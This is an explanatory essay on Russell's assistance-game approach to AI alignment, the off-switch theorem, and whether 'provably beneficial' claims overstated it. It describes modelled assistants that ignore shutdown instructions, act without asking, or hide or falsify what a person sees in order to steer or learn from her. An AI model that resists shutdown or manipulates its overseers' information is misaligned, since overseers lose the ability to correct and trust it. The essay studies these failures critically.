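# Did Framing AI Alignment as Uncertainty About Human Objectives Make It Look Too Easy?

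## What does it mean to make a machine uncertain about human objectives?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's leading textbook, has proposed a new foundation for AI to address this problem. He argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Many researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI agree that fixed goals are a problem but doubt his solution. They think it leaves out the hardest part, which is a rule by which a machine can reliably learn from people what they want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an exchange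 between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of his best-known critics, in which they did not reach agreement.

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 to develop the idea. According to his *Progress Report* (2020), the center had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students, and almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Several of the objections come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which was publishing on the control of advanced AI before CHAI existed.

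### The standard model

Russell calls the approach he rejects the "standard model". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes it as people defining the objective and the machine doing the rest. A route planner receives a destination and a number for each stretch of road, such as its travel time, and finds the path with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which attaches a number to whatever happens, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The more general term is a utility function, which scores outcomes so that an agent can act to make the score as high as possible. The idea rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), then one can describe the agent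 as maximising expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

All of this leaves open where the utility function comes from, and designers who write it themselves can get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that gave Russell's proposal its mathematical form, takes an example from his textbook. If the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner reward it for the action of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to clean up some dirt, dump it on the floor, and clean it up again, for as long as the battery lasts. The robot is working correctly, since this policy maximises exactly the quantity its designers wrote down.

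In a living room this is a nuisance, and the owner rewrites the reward. Russell is concerned with machines whose owners could not do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and to defend itself against interference, because interference would stop it from achieving the objective. He also thinks the problem has already arrived on a smaller scale, and writes that social media algorithms that select content to maximise clicks will learn to change their users into more predictable clickers. This second claim is weaker than the first. He supports it with a magazine article that he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

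### Three principles

Russell replaces the standard model with three principles, which he sets out for a general audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He intends them as guidance for people who design machines, not as code.

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

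Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of gambles over complete futures, which in principle covers everything anyone could care about and how much risk they would accept to get it. Nobody could write such a ranking down, which is the reason for the second principle. He also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the artifacts people leave behind.

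The second principle changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can learn more from people about the true objective while it is running. A machine that is unsure which of several objectives is right, and has no prospect of learning, can average them, weighting each by its probability, and pursue the average. It then behaves just like a machine with a fixed objective, as in the standard model. Russell concedes this, but argues that when more evidence may still arrive, the machine can do better by asking, watching or waiting than by acting on the average at once.

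The Astral Codex Ten essay gives an everyday example of such learning. A babysitting robot takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with the fixed objective "take the children to the park on Saturdays" still tries to take them. If its objective is instead to do whatever the mother wants, it treats her behaviour as evidence of what that is.

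The amount of evidence needed can be calculated, as some invented numbers show. The robot begins with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Suppose it gives a 95 per cent probability that the mother wants the outing and 5 per cent that she does not, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that she would barricade the door one time in a thousand if she wanted the outing, and half the time if she did not. The barricade is then 500 times as likely if she does not want the outing, so the odds that she wants it shift from 19 to 1 to 19 to 500. The *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is therefore about 4 per cent that she wants the outing. The robot stays at home, even though no programmer anticipated a fire.

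### From watching people to playing a game with them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It looks for the rewards that would explain their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds behaviour. Russell proposed IRL in 1998, and by the mid-2010s some researchers hoped it might serve for alignment. Lawrence Chan, who joined CHAI as an intern in 2017, recalls the naive version of the plan in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. It was to infer the reward function that represents human values from a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. He adds that people knew at the time that this was naive.

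Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach a robot what a person wants. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee could adopt that desire as its own. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that the *person* gets what the person wants. The second flaw is deeper. IRL assumes that the person does a task efficiently while the robot watches, but efficient performance is often poor teaching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will explain the steps, point out where the spare beans are, and let it try. The robot might also ask what a button does. A model in which the robot only observes leaves out these interactions.

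They therefore recast the problem as a game for two players, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which most writers now call an *assistance game*. It has these components:

- a set of states *S*, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions for the person, *A*ᴴ, and another for the machine, *A*ᴿ;
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
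- a set Θ of possible values for a parameter θ (theta), which stands for what the person wants;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over starting states and values of θ, known to both players;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from *P*₀. Only the person sees θ, so the machine's prior comes from *P*₀. At each step both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and collect the same reward. Their shared score is the expected sum *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …, where *Rₜ* is the reward at step *t*. Because the reward is the person's, the machine has no interests of its own that could conflict with it. The game includes no separate instruction to teach or learn, so any teaching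 or learning occurs because it raises the shared score.

The form of θ depends on the task. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where θ is a house plan that the human player has in mind but the assistant cannot see. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too high. The player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. They suggest that for a programming assistant, θ might be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

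### A worked case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who values paperclips and staples. One paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and one staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot moves second and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its prior on θ is uniform, meaning that every value is equally likely.

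If the robot had to act before seeing anything, it would make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. That bundle is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of a single item is worth only 45 on average. Now suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and otherwise one of each. When the robot sees her make two staples, it rules out every value of θ from 1/3 upwards. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are now worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed bundle, so the robot makes 90 staples.

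Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot has no further chance to learn, as here, its best policy is to act as though the mean of its posterior were the true θ. This is the averaging that Russell described. The robot is still unsure whether θ is 0.05 or 0.3, but its doubt no longer makes a difference to what it does.

The same example shows why a person might depart from efficient behaviour. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to act this way will infer from two staples that θ is below 1/2, and will make 90 more. Those are worth 45.9 to her, whereas the mixed bundle would have been worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. More generally, one of each followed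 by the mixed bundle is worth 51, and two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). The first is better when θ exceeds 41/92, which is the lower limit the paper derives for the optimal strategy. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92.

The inference depends heavily on the rule the robot assumes for how preferences lead to action. When the person chooses two staples, the mean of θ is 1/6 under the first rule and 1/4 under the second, where she considers only her own turn. A designer has to provide this rule, as well as the prior. The three principles make behaviour the evidence but don't specify how to interpret it.

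Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the value of teaching in a simulation. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid on which some regions carried more reward than others. The robot then started from a random place and acted on what it had inferred about the rewards. One kind of demonstrator headed for the highest reward and stayed there. The other chose its path partly to teach the robot, so it also visited the second-best region. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward when it learned from the teaching demonstrator. But both demonstrators were algorithms, and the researchers designed the teaching one around the robot's method of inference. The experiment shows that good teaching would help such a robot, but it didn't test whether people teach that way.

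Games in which two players act on different information generally take an enormous amount of computation to solve. The assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it can be rewritten as a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that an optimal machine needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. They note that the calculation treats both players as though someone could program them with a joint plan in advance, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". Even the simpler problem can be very hard, and for years researchers studied small cases. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the earlier games as having around ten or fewer possible values of θ, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. Their own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

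### Corrigibility

Uncertainty about objectives can make household robots less literal-minded, which would be interesting in itself, but it became important to AI safety because of a different problem. MIRI had named that problem *corrigibility* two years before the assistance game appeared. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on it by Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent has, by default, an incentive to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed.

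The incentive follows from the standard model. Suppose a machine's utility function counts paperclips, and its owners decide they would prefer staples. If the machine lets them reprogram it, there will be fewer paperclips, so cooperating scores worse on the only measure it has. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains Russell's alternative by imagining that the owner has written the utility function on a piece of paper, sealed it in an envelope and locked it in a safe deposit box. The machine must maximise whatever the paper says. It may guess "paperclips" and start making them, but if the owner objects, the objection is evidence about what the paper says, and the machine now does best by stopping. In the assistance game, θ takes the place of the envelope. In 2017 the same Berkeley group used a small model of an off switch to argue that a machine in this position has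 a reason to let a person turn it off.

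## Why would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which they published at a conference in 2017, reduced the shutdown problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to a person. The person knows *U*. The robot doesn't, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. It moves first, and it can:

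- act at once, bypassing the person (by disabling the off switch, for example), which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means telling the person what it proposes and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game.

### The result for a rational person

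Suppose the person lets the robot go ahead whenever *U* is at least 0, and otherwise switches it off. Deferring then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when *U* is negative. Before the person answers, it is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the expected value under the robot's probabilities. A robot that doesn't defer can get E[*U*] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so the best it can do is max(E[*U*], 0). Now, whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the average of either:

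E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone is how much better it expects deferring to the person to be than the better of its two alternatives, acting or switching itself off. Deferring avoids the harm the person would prevent, which is its advantage over acting, and gains the benefit the person would allow, which is its advantage over switching off. The incentive equals the smaller of these two amounts.

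Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +40 with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 28 − 18 = 10. Deferring to a person is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 39.0 and deferring 39.6, so deferring is still better, but only by 0.6. The last column of the table covers a person who gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

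| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 28 | 25.7 |
| 0.99 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 37.59 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the argument to a standard theorem of decision theory, which holds that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The person's answer tells the robot whether *U* is positive or negative, which is information the robot can use. This works only if the answer depends on *U*. If lightning might switch the robot off at random, waiting for it is worth a weighted average of E[*U*] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Such a robot gains nothing from a possible lightning strike and usually has a reason to guard against one. The result improved on MIRI's corrigibility report, which had found a way to make a machine at best indifferent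 between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot strictly prefers to keep the switch working.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that deferring is at least as good in expectation as acting or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative. Some of its assumptions are explicit in the paper and others are built into the game:

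- The robot already has the person's utility as its objective.
- The person knows what the action is worth and chooses correctly, and the robot believes this.
- The robot hears the answer correctly.
- The person's answer is the robot's only source of further information about *U*.
- Asking costs nothing, in time or otherwise.
- There is one decision, and nothing happens afterwards.
- The robot maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

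The off-switch result assumes a machine that already optimises a human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a different route to machines that accept shutdown, objects to this assumption, calling it "a difficult open problem" to get an AI system to optimise a human's utility at all.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the last assumption. The theorem about free information, which Neth traces to a 1967 proof by I. J. Good, applies only to an agent that is certain it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. An agent that allows for some chance of updating wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information, and then it has no reason to ask. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can also refuse, since evidence is sometimes misleading. Neth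 shows that deference isn't guaranteed for such agents, but doesn't estimate how often they would decline to defer. Such cases may be rare for a system that updates nearly correctly.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. They show that if a robot is completely certain of *U*, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational.

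The table shows what happens between these extremes. At a 5 per cent error rate the first robot still does better by deferring, but the confident one now does better by acting. One can solve for the error rate at which the robot stops deferring. It is about 39 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the more reliable a person has to be to hold its deference. (What this implies for a machine that keeps learning is the subject of a separate objection, taken up later.)

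In their own analysis, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action proceed with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is never wrong, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

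π′ is the slope of π, so the first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly her answer responds to *U*. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot defers only if the first term exceeds the second.

A designer might try to make a robot defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect on a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Further uncertainty gave the robot more incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

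Normal distributions and this particular error curve are convenient choices that may not fit real people. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both. They treat a fallible person as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and minimises it otherwise, and they let that probability depend on whether the action is good or bad. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers only: the probability *p* that the action is good, its average value *g* if good, its average value −*l* if bad, and the probabilities *r*₊ and *r*₋ that the person answers correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

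*p* *r*₊ *g* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₋) *l*.

(The printed theorem has an error in its second term, and this version comes from the proof.) Subtracting the value of acting, *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, shows that the robot prefers deferring to acting when the harm the person would stop, (1 − *p*) *r*₋ *l*, exceeds the benefit she would mistakenly block, *p*(1 − *r*₊) *g*. For the confident robot in the table, the harm is 0.57 and the benefit is 1.98, so it acts.

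The rule also distinguishes deference from safety, which the original theorem does not. Consider a person who never blocks a good action but allows 95 per cent of bad ones. She would stop little harm but block no benefit, so even the confident robot defers to her, although her oversight is almost worthless. The same robot would not defer to a strict supervisor who catches every bad action but blocks one good action in twenty.

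In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a person who sometimes minimises her own utility is a strange model of human error, and that the robot in this version learns nothing about what she wants. In their version, she reports comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and makes mistakes when the options are nearly equal. The robot fits a statistical model to the comparisons and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. They recover the earlier results, including that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

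A robot mishearing a person has the same effect as the person making an error. Neth describes an assistant that must decide whether to book a hotel and sometimes mistakes a yes for a no. If the person in the table never errs but the robot mishears 5 per cent of her answers, the last column is unchanged.

### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

An assistant in use faces many decisions, and switching it off prevents it from making the later ones. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the game to account for this. The robot has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It can also do nothing for a round, and the person can tell it to shut down but can't force it to. Suppose it proposes the first action in round one and she tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and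 99 rounds remain. Its best policy is therefore to ignore the instruction, do nothing until the next round, and propose the second action. The person has made no mistake, but the robot disobeys because her only way to reject an action is to tell it to shut down.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third reply, "wait". A rational person will now say "shut down" only if no available action is worth taking, so the robot again has no reason to resist.

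The repair depends on her judging well, which gets harder in longer games because the robot may propose plans with many steps and branches. If the robot knows that she wrongly rejects a good plan 10 per cent of the time, it may sometimes do better by ignoring her. They suggest asking her only about small, simple actions, but this means more questions, which take time and attention. A household robot that checks before it picks up each mug is nearly useless. Once the robot accounts for the burden of asking, its best policy is to act without asking whenever that burden outweighs the expected gain from an answer. In the table, that gain is 18 for the first robot and 0.6 for the confident one.

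Freedman and Gleave are fairly hopeful. Their disobedient robots mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected, so corrigibility "may fail gracefully". This describes the 100-round example fairly, but it is much less convincing when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the confident robot proposes its action to someone who errs 5 per cent of the time, and she tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good falls from 99 per cent to about 84 per cent, and acting still has an expected value of about 24. If she can't force the robot to stop, its best policy is to take the action she rejected.

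One commenter thought the essay put too much weight on irrationality. The commenter argued that a robot can cope well enough with an irrational person if it knows precisely how she is irrational, and that the serious trouble comes from misspecification, when its model of her is wrong. The commenter also doubted that small actions are safe to approve one at a time, since a person can't judge the individual bits a machine sends over an internet connection. A reply on the essay's behalf agreed with both points.

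### When the person and the machine see different things

In all these games the person knows what the action is worth. This assumption naturally expresses the idea that people are the authority on their own preferences, but the value of an action also depends on facts, and the machine may know facts that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, gives each player a partial view of the situation and keeps everything else favourable. The person is rational, the players' goals are identical, and asking carries no penalty.

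In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
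|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person must decide with only her own half of the information. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does best when the assistant runs the old code without asking and defers only with the new code, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. So the optimal assistant sometimes acts without asking the person, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

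Garber and colleagues also show that there is still an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always defers if it has no information the person lacks, or if it can communicate everything it has observed. Outside these cases, the obvious remedies can reduce deference, including giving the person more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the best assistant now runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. She can make finer decisions in the cases that reach her, which changes the best way to divide the work between them. They prove that giving the assistant less information, or a limited channel for sending messages, can also reduce deference.

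Garber and colleagues argue that this matters even though the person is better off by her own standards in every example, because the payoff function in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. A machine that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could then be harming her. I think this is right, but it moves the problem from the machine's incentive to defer to the accuracy of its objective.

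A person may also hold the switch but see too little to use it well. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the person's goals would ever restrict what she sees. An action counts as interference if it leaves her with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. The paper finds three reasons such an assistant might interfere.

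The first reason for an assistant to hide things is that doing so can convey information. For example, a person lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and picks one to install. The assistant has information on which versions are compatible with her other software but can only remove entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If it could tell her which version to choose, it would no longer have this reason to hide any.

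An assistant may also interfere with what its user sees to learn her preferences. Suppose it wants to know whether she prefers machines built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but both available machines use ordinary processors. It can make one look like a graphics machine and watch which she picks. Here too, the incentive disappears if the assistant and user can communicate freely, though Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes effort and sometimes fails.

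The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. If her errors follow the curve described earlier, with β = 1, her choice is worth about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual. She does slightly worse with the manual because she sometimes learns from it that the settings are close in value, which makes her more likely to choose wrongly.

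Emmons and colleagues then simulated a person choosing among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. The assistant could hide products from her. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. When she was more reliable, hiding products did more harm, because it also destroyed information that only she had. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing. The trials used a formula to simulate the person, so they don't show how real people would respond to such an assistant.

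### The standing of the result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an objective under which a machine gains by keeping its off switch working, and they explained why. A careful reader in 2017 could conclude from this that a capable machine need not resist shutdown, and could also see much of what might go wrong. The researchers worked out the effect of human error and left repeated decisions and misspecification to future work. They also warned that a robot with another source of information about *U* might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

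At that time, human error looked like the main threat, and better-informed people and better questions looked like sensible remedies. Two papers by Garber, Emmons and their colleagues make this view harder to maintain. Russell co-authored both, and the work comes largely from his own center. The assistants in these papers bypass or manage a rational person because they have information she lacks, and such information is part of why people want capable assistants. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

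Recent papers state the conditions under which the result holds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) requires calibrated uncertainty in the machine and sufficiently rational interventions from the person, and notes that deference degrades when either weakens. Other work no longer relies on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber's game and specifies a small set of utilities meant to guarantee corrigibility directly. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to defer, but that reason can be outweighed by the burden of asking, the expected harm from a human mistake, or the value of what the machine knows and the person does not.

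## Was the approach presented as a solution?

The off-switch theorem covers one decision in a small game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were open about its limits. Russell then explained the idea to much larger audiences in talks, magazine articles, lectures and a book. Some critics think those audiences came to believe that the control problem had an answer. It is much harder to establish what people took from Russell's claims than what he claimed, which is on record.

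### The TED talk

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk watched more than a million times, Russell (2017) presented the off-switch argument as a story about a robot that fetches coffee. If the robot has a fixed objective, it disables its off switch and perhaps tasers the other Starbucks customers in case they interfere. If it is uncertain about the objective, it reasons that the human would switch it off only for doing something wrong, so it leaves the switch alone. Russell then said that one can prove a theorem that such a robot is "provably beneficial to the human", and that people are "provably better off" with it than without it.

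In the next sentence he called this "a very simple example" and a "first step". He spent more than four of his remaining six minutes or so on difficulties. People behave badly and make mistakes, and a machine has to weigh many people's preferences against one another, which he thought was probably the hardest part. He did not expect the problem to "get solved very quickly".

The robot's reasoning assumes that the human never switches it off by mistake. Russell included this assumption among the robot's thoughts without saying that the theorem depends on it. He returned to the point when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked whether designers could hardwire a rule to comply with every shutdown attempt. Russell called that "a terrible idea" and gave the example of the child in the self-driving car.

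Anderson also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the robot is supposed to learn, and that "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct", because its designers will have built it to interpret the evidence correctly. This was his weakest answer, because a machine can become certain of something false if its prior or its model of people is wrong, and Russell assumed that both would be right. Still, Anderson ended by saying how much he hoped Russell would figure this out, so at least one listener understood that the problem was open.

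### What "provably" can mean

Russell had been more exact three months earlier in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), a set of conference slides that laid out a research plan. Researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot can solve it arbitrarily well. They then try to prove a "desired theorem", that the human is better off with the robot, and afterwards move the framework gradually towards reality. On a separate slide, he calls the off-switch result a theorem, without the word "desired". In the TED talk, he described the off-switch theorem in the words he had used for the desired one.

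The stronger wording is accurate for the off-switch game, since a robot that defers to a person who never errs can't leave her worse off than having no robot. This extends to any assistance game in which the machine can do nothing and doing nothing leaves the person where she would be without it. One possible joint plan is for her to act as she would alone while the machine stays idle, so the best joint plan has an expected score at least as high.

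The proof is valid, but it is about a model. It applies if both players follow the best plan, the reward in the game is what the human really wants, and the machine's prior matches how common each set of preferences is. Even then, it shows a benefit on average, not for every person.

The confident robot from the earlier table shows what happens when a premise is false. It assigns a 99 per cent probability to its action being worth +40 rather than −60, so it acts without asking people who err 5 per cent of the time. When its probabilities are right, people gain 39 on average, although one in a hundred loses 60. Now suppose its designers got the probabilities wrong, and the action is good for only 30 per cent of people. The robot still acts without asking, and the average result is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 60 = −30, which is worse than having no robot. The theorem is still correct, because it covers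 only robots with the right probabilities.

Russell also used "provably beneficial" as the name of a goal. In the January slides, he says CHAI's purpose is to reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems. He compares AI researchers with civil engineers, who say that they design bridges and don't need to add that the bridges stay up. In a 2017 essay with almost the same title as the slides, he likewise argues that researchers need to learn how to build such systems. Used this way, the phrase sets a standard for the field, which someone can endorse without thinking that anybody has met it. Listeners had to work out from context whether he meant a result or a goal.

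In *Human Compatible*, he addressed the ambiguity. The chapter called "Provably Beneficial AI" describes the sort of theorem he would like to have, which would show that a machine built to a certain specification is very likely to serve people almost as well as any machine with the same capabilities could. He adds that researchers are a long way from proving this for really intelligent machines in the real world. He is bolder in the preface, where he writes that the last part of the book suggests a way "to ensure that machines remain beneficial to humans, forever". The book has 27 pages on the approach, followed by 35 on the complications that people introduce. The final chapter is titled "Problem Solved?".

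### "Guaranteed to be beneficial to us"

Russell used his most emphatic wording in *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article for general readers published in Science Focus in November 2018. He defines machines as beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives", and writes that a mathematical framework leads to machines that are provably beneficial in this sense. Researchers define a formal problem, and if machines solve it, "they are guaranteed to be beneficial to us". He outlines this problem, the assistance game, and says that a machine playing it well will ask permission and let people switch it off. He also says his colleagues have already applied the approach successfully to realistic problems, such as self-driving cars that interact with human drivers.

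In the same article, Russell cautions that the initial results are for "a simplified and idealised setting" and says that his group is working on two main sources of difficulty.

One difficulty is that there are many humans. A machine that maximises total happiness could give nearly everything to a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being whose joys and miseries are far greater than everyone else's. People might also pretend to be utility monsters to get a larger share. Such a machine might also be hard to sell. Russell imagines a robot that, when its owner comes home hungry and asks for dinner, tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves.

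The other difficulty is that real humans don't reliably act on their preferences. A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, so a machine needs to know how people make decisions to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Russell writes that "we are mostly in the dark at present" about this. People may not even have consistent preferences. Russell cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it can disagree about whether it was desirable. Preferences also change, and a machine might change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell adds that even if researchers solve all this, they will still have to stop malicious people from misusing AI and everyone else from relying on it so heavily that they lose the ability to run their own civilisation.

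The article as a whole makes clear that Russell did not think the work was finished. The sentence that states his guarantee also makes it conditional on the machine solving the formal problem. The guarantee further requires that the formal problem describe real people, but this only becomes clear several paragraphs later.

The article is more misleading about where the remaining work lies. Almost every difficulty Russell lists comes from people: they are numerous, irrational and changeable, and some are malicious. He doesn't discuss how engineers would get a machine to adopt human preferences as its objective, or whether it would keep deferring after it had learned a great deal. His critics in AI safety consider these gaps the most serious. A reader would learn that hard problems remained, but could still conclude that the machine's side of the problem needed little further work.

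### Later statements

In later statements, Russell mostly claimed that provably beneficial AI can exist, which is weaker than a guarantee. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), he called it "possible and desirable" and listed open difficulties with real humans. He used the same phrase in *The Future of AI*, a 2021 lecture to Berkeley students, and described misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved". In the opening chapter of the fourth edition of their textbook (2020), Russell and Norvig introduce the idea as a goal for the field, writing that they ultimately want agents that are provably beneficial to humans.

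Russell made much the same case in a conference keynote in 2022. The abstract, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Alan Turing was right to worry about losing control of machines but wrong to think that doom was inevitable, and that "we need to develop a new kind of AI". In an interview that autumn, published as *AI and uncertainty*, he made the different and stronger claim that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". In the TED talk, he had expected the machine to become more certain as it learned. The two remarks are consistent if the machine never becomes completely certain, but whether it keeps deferring to humans depends heavily on how much uncertainty remains.

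Researchers at his center, CHAI, have written about related methods in plainer terms. A 2024 paper by four of them examines whether an agent that asks for help when uncertain can avoid pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. CHAI summarises the answer as "mostly yes, although our current methods have substantial weaknesses".

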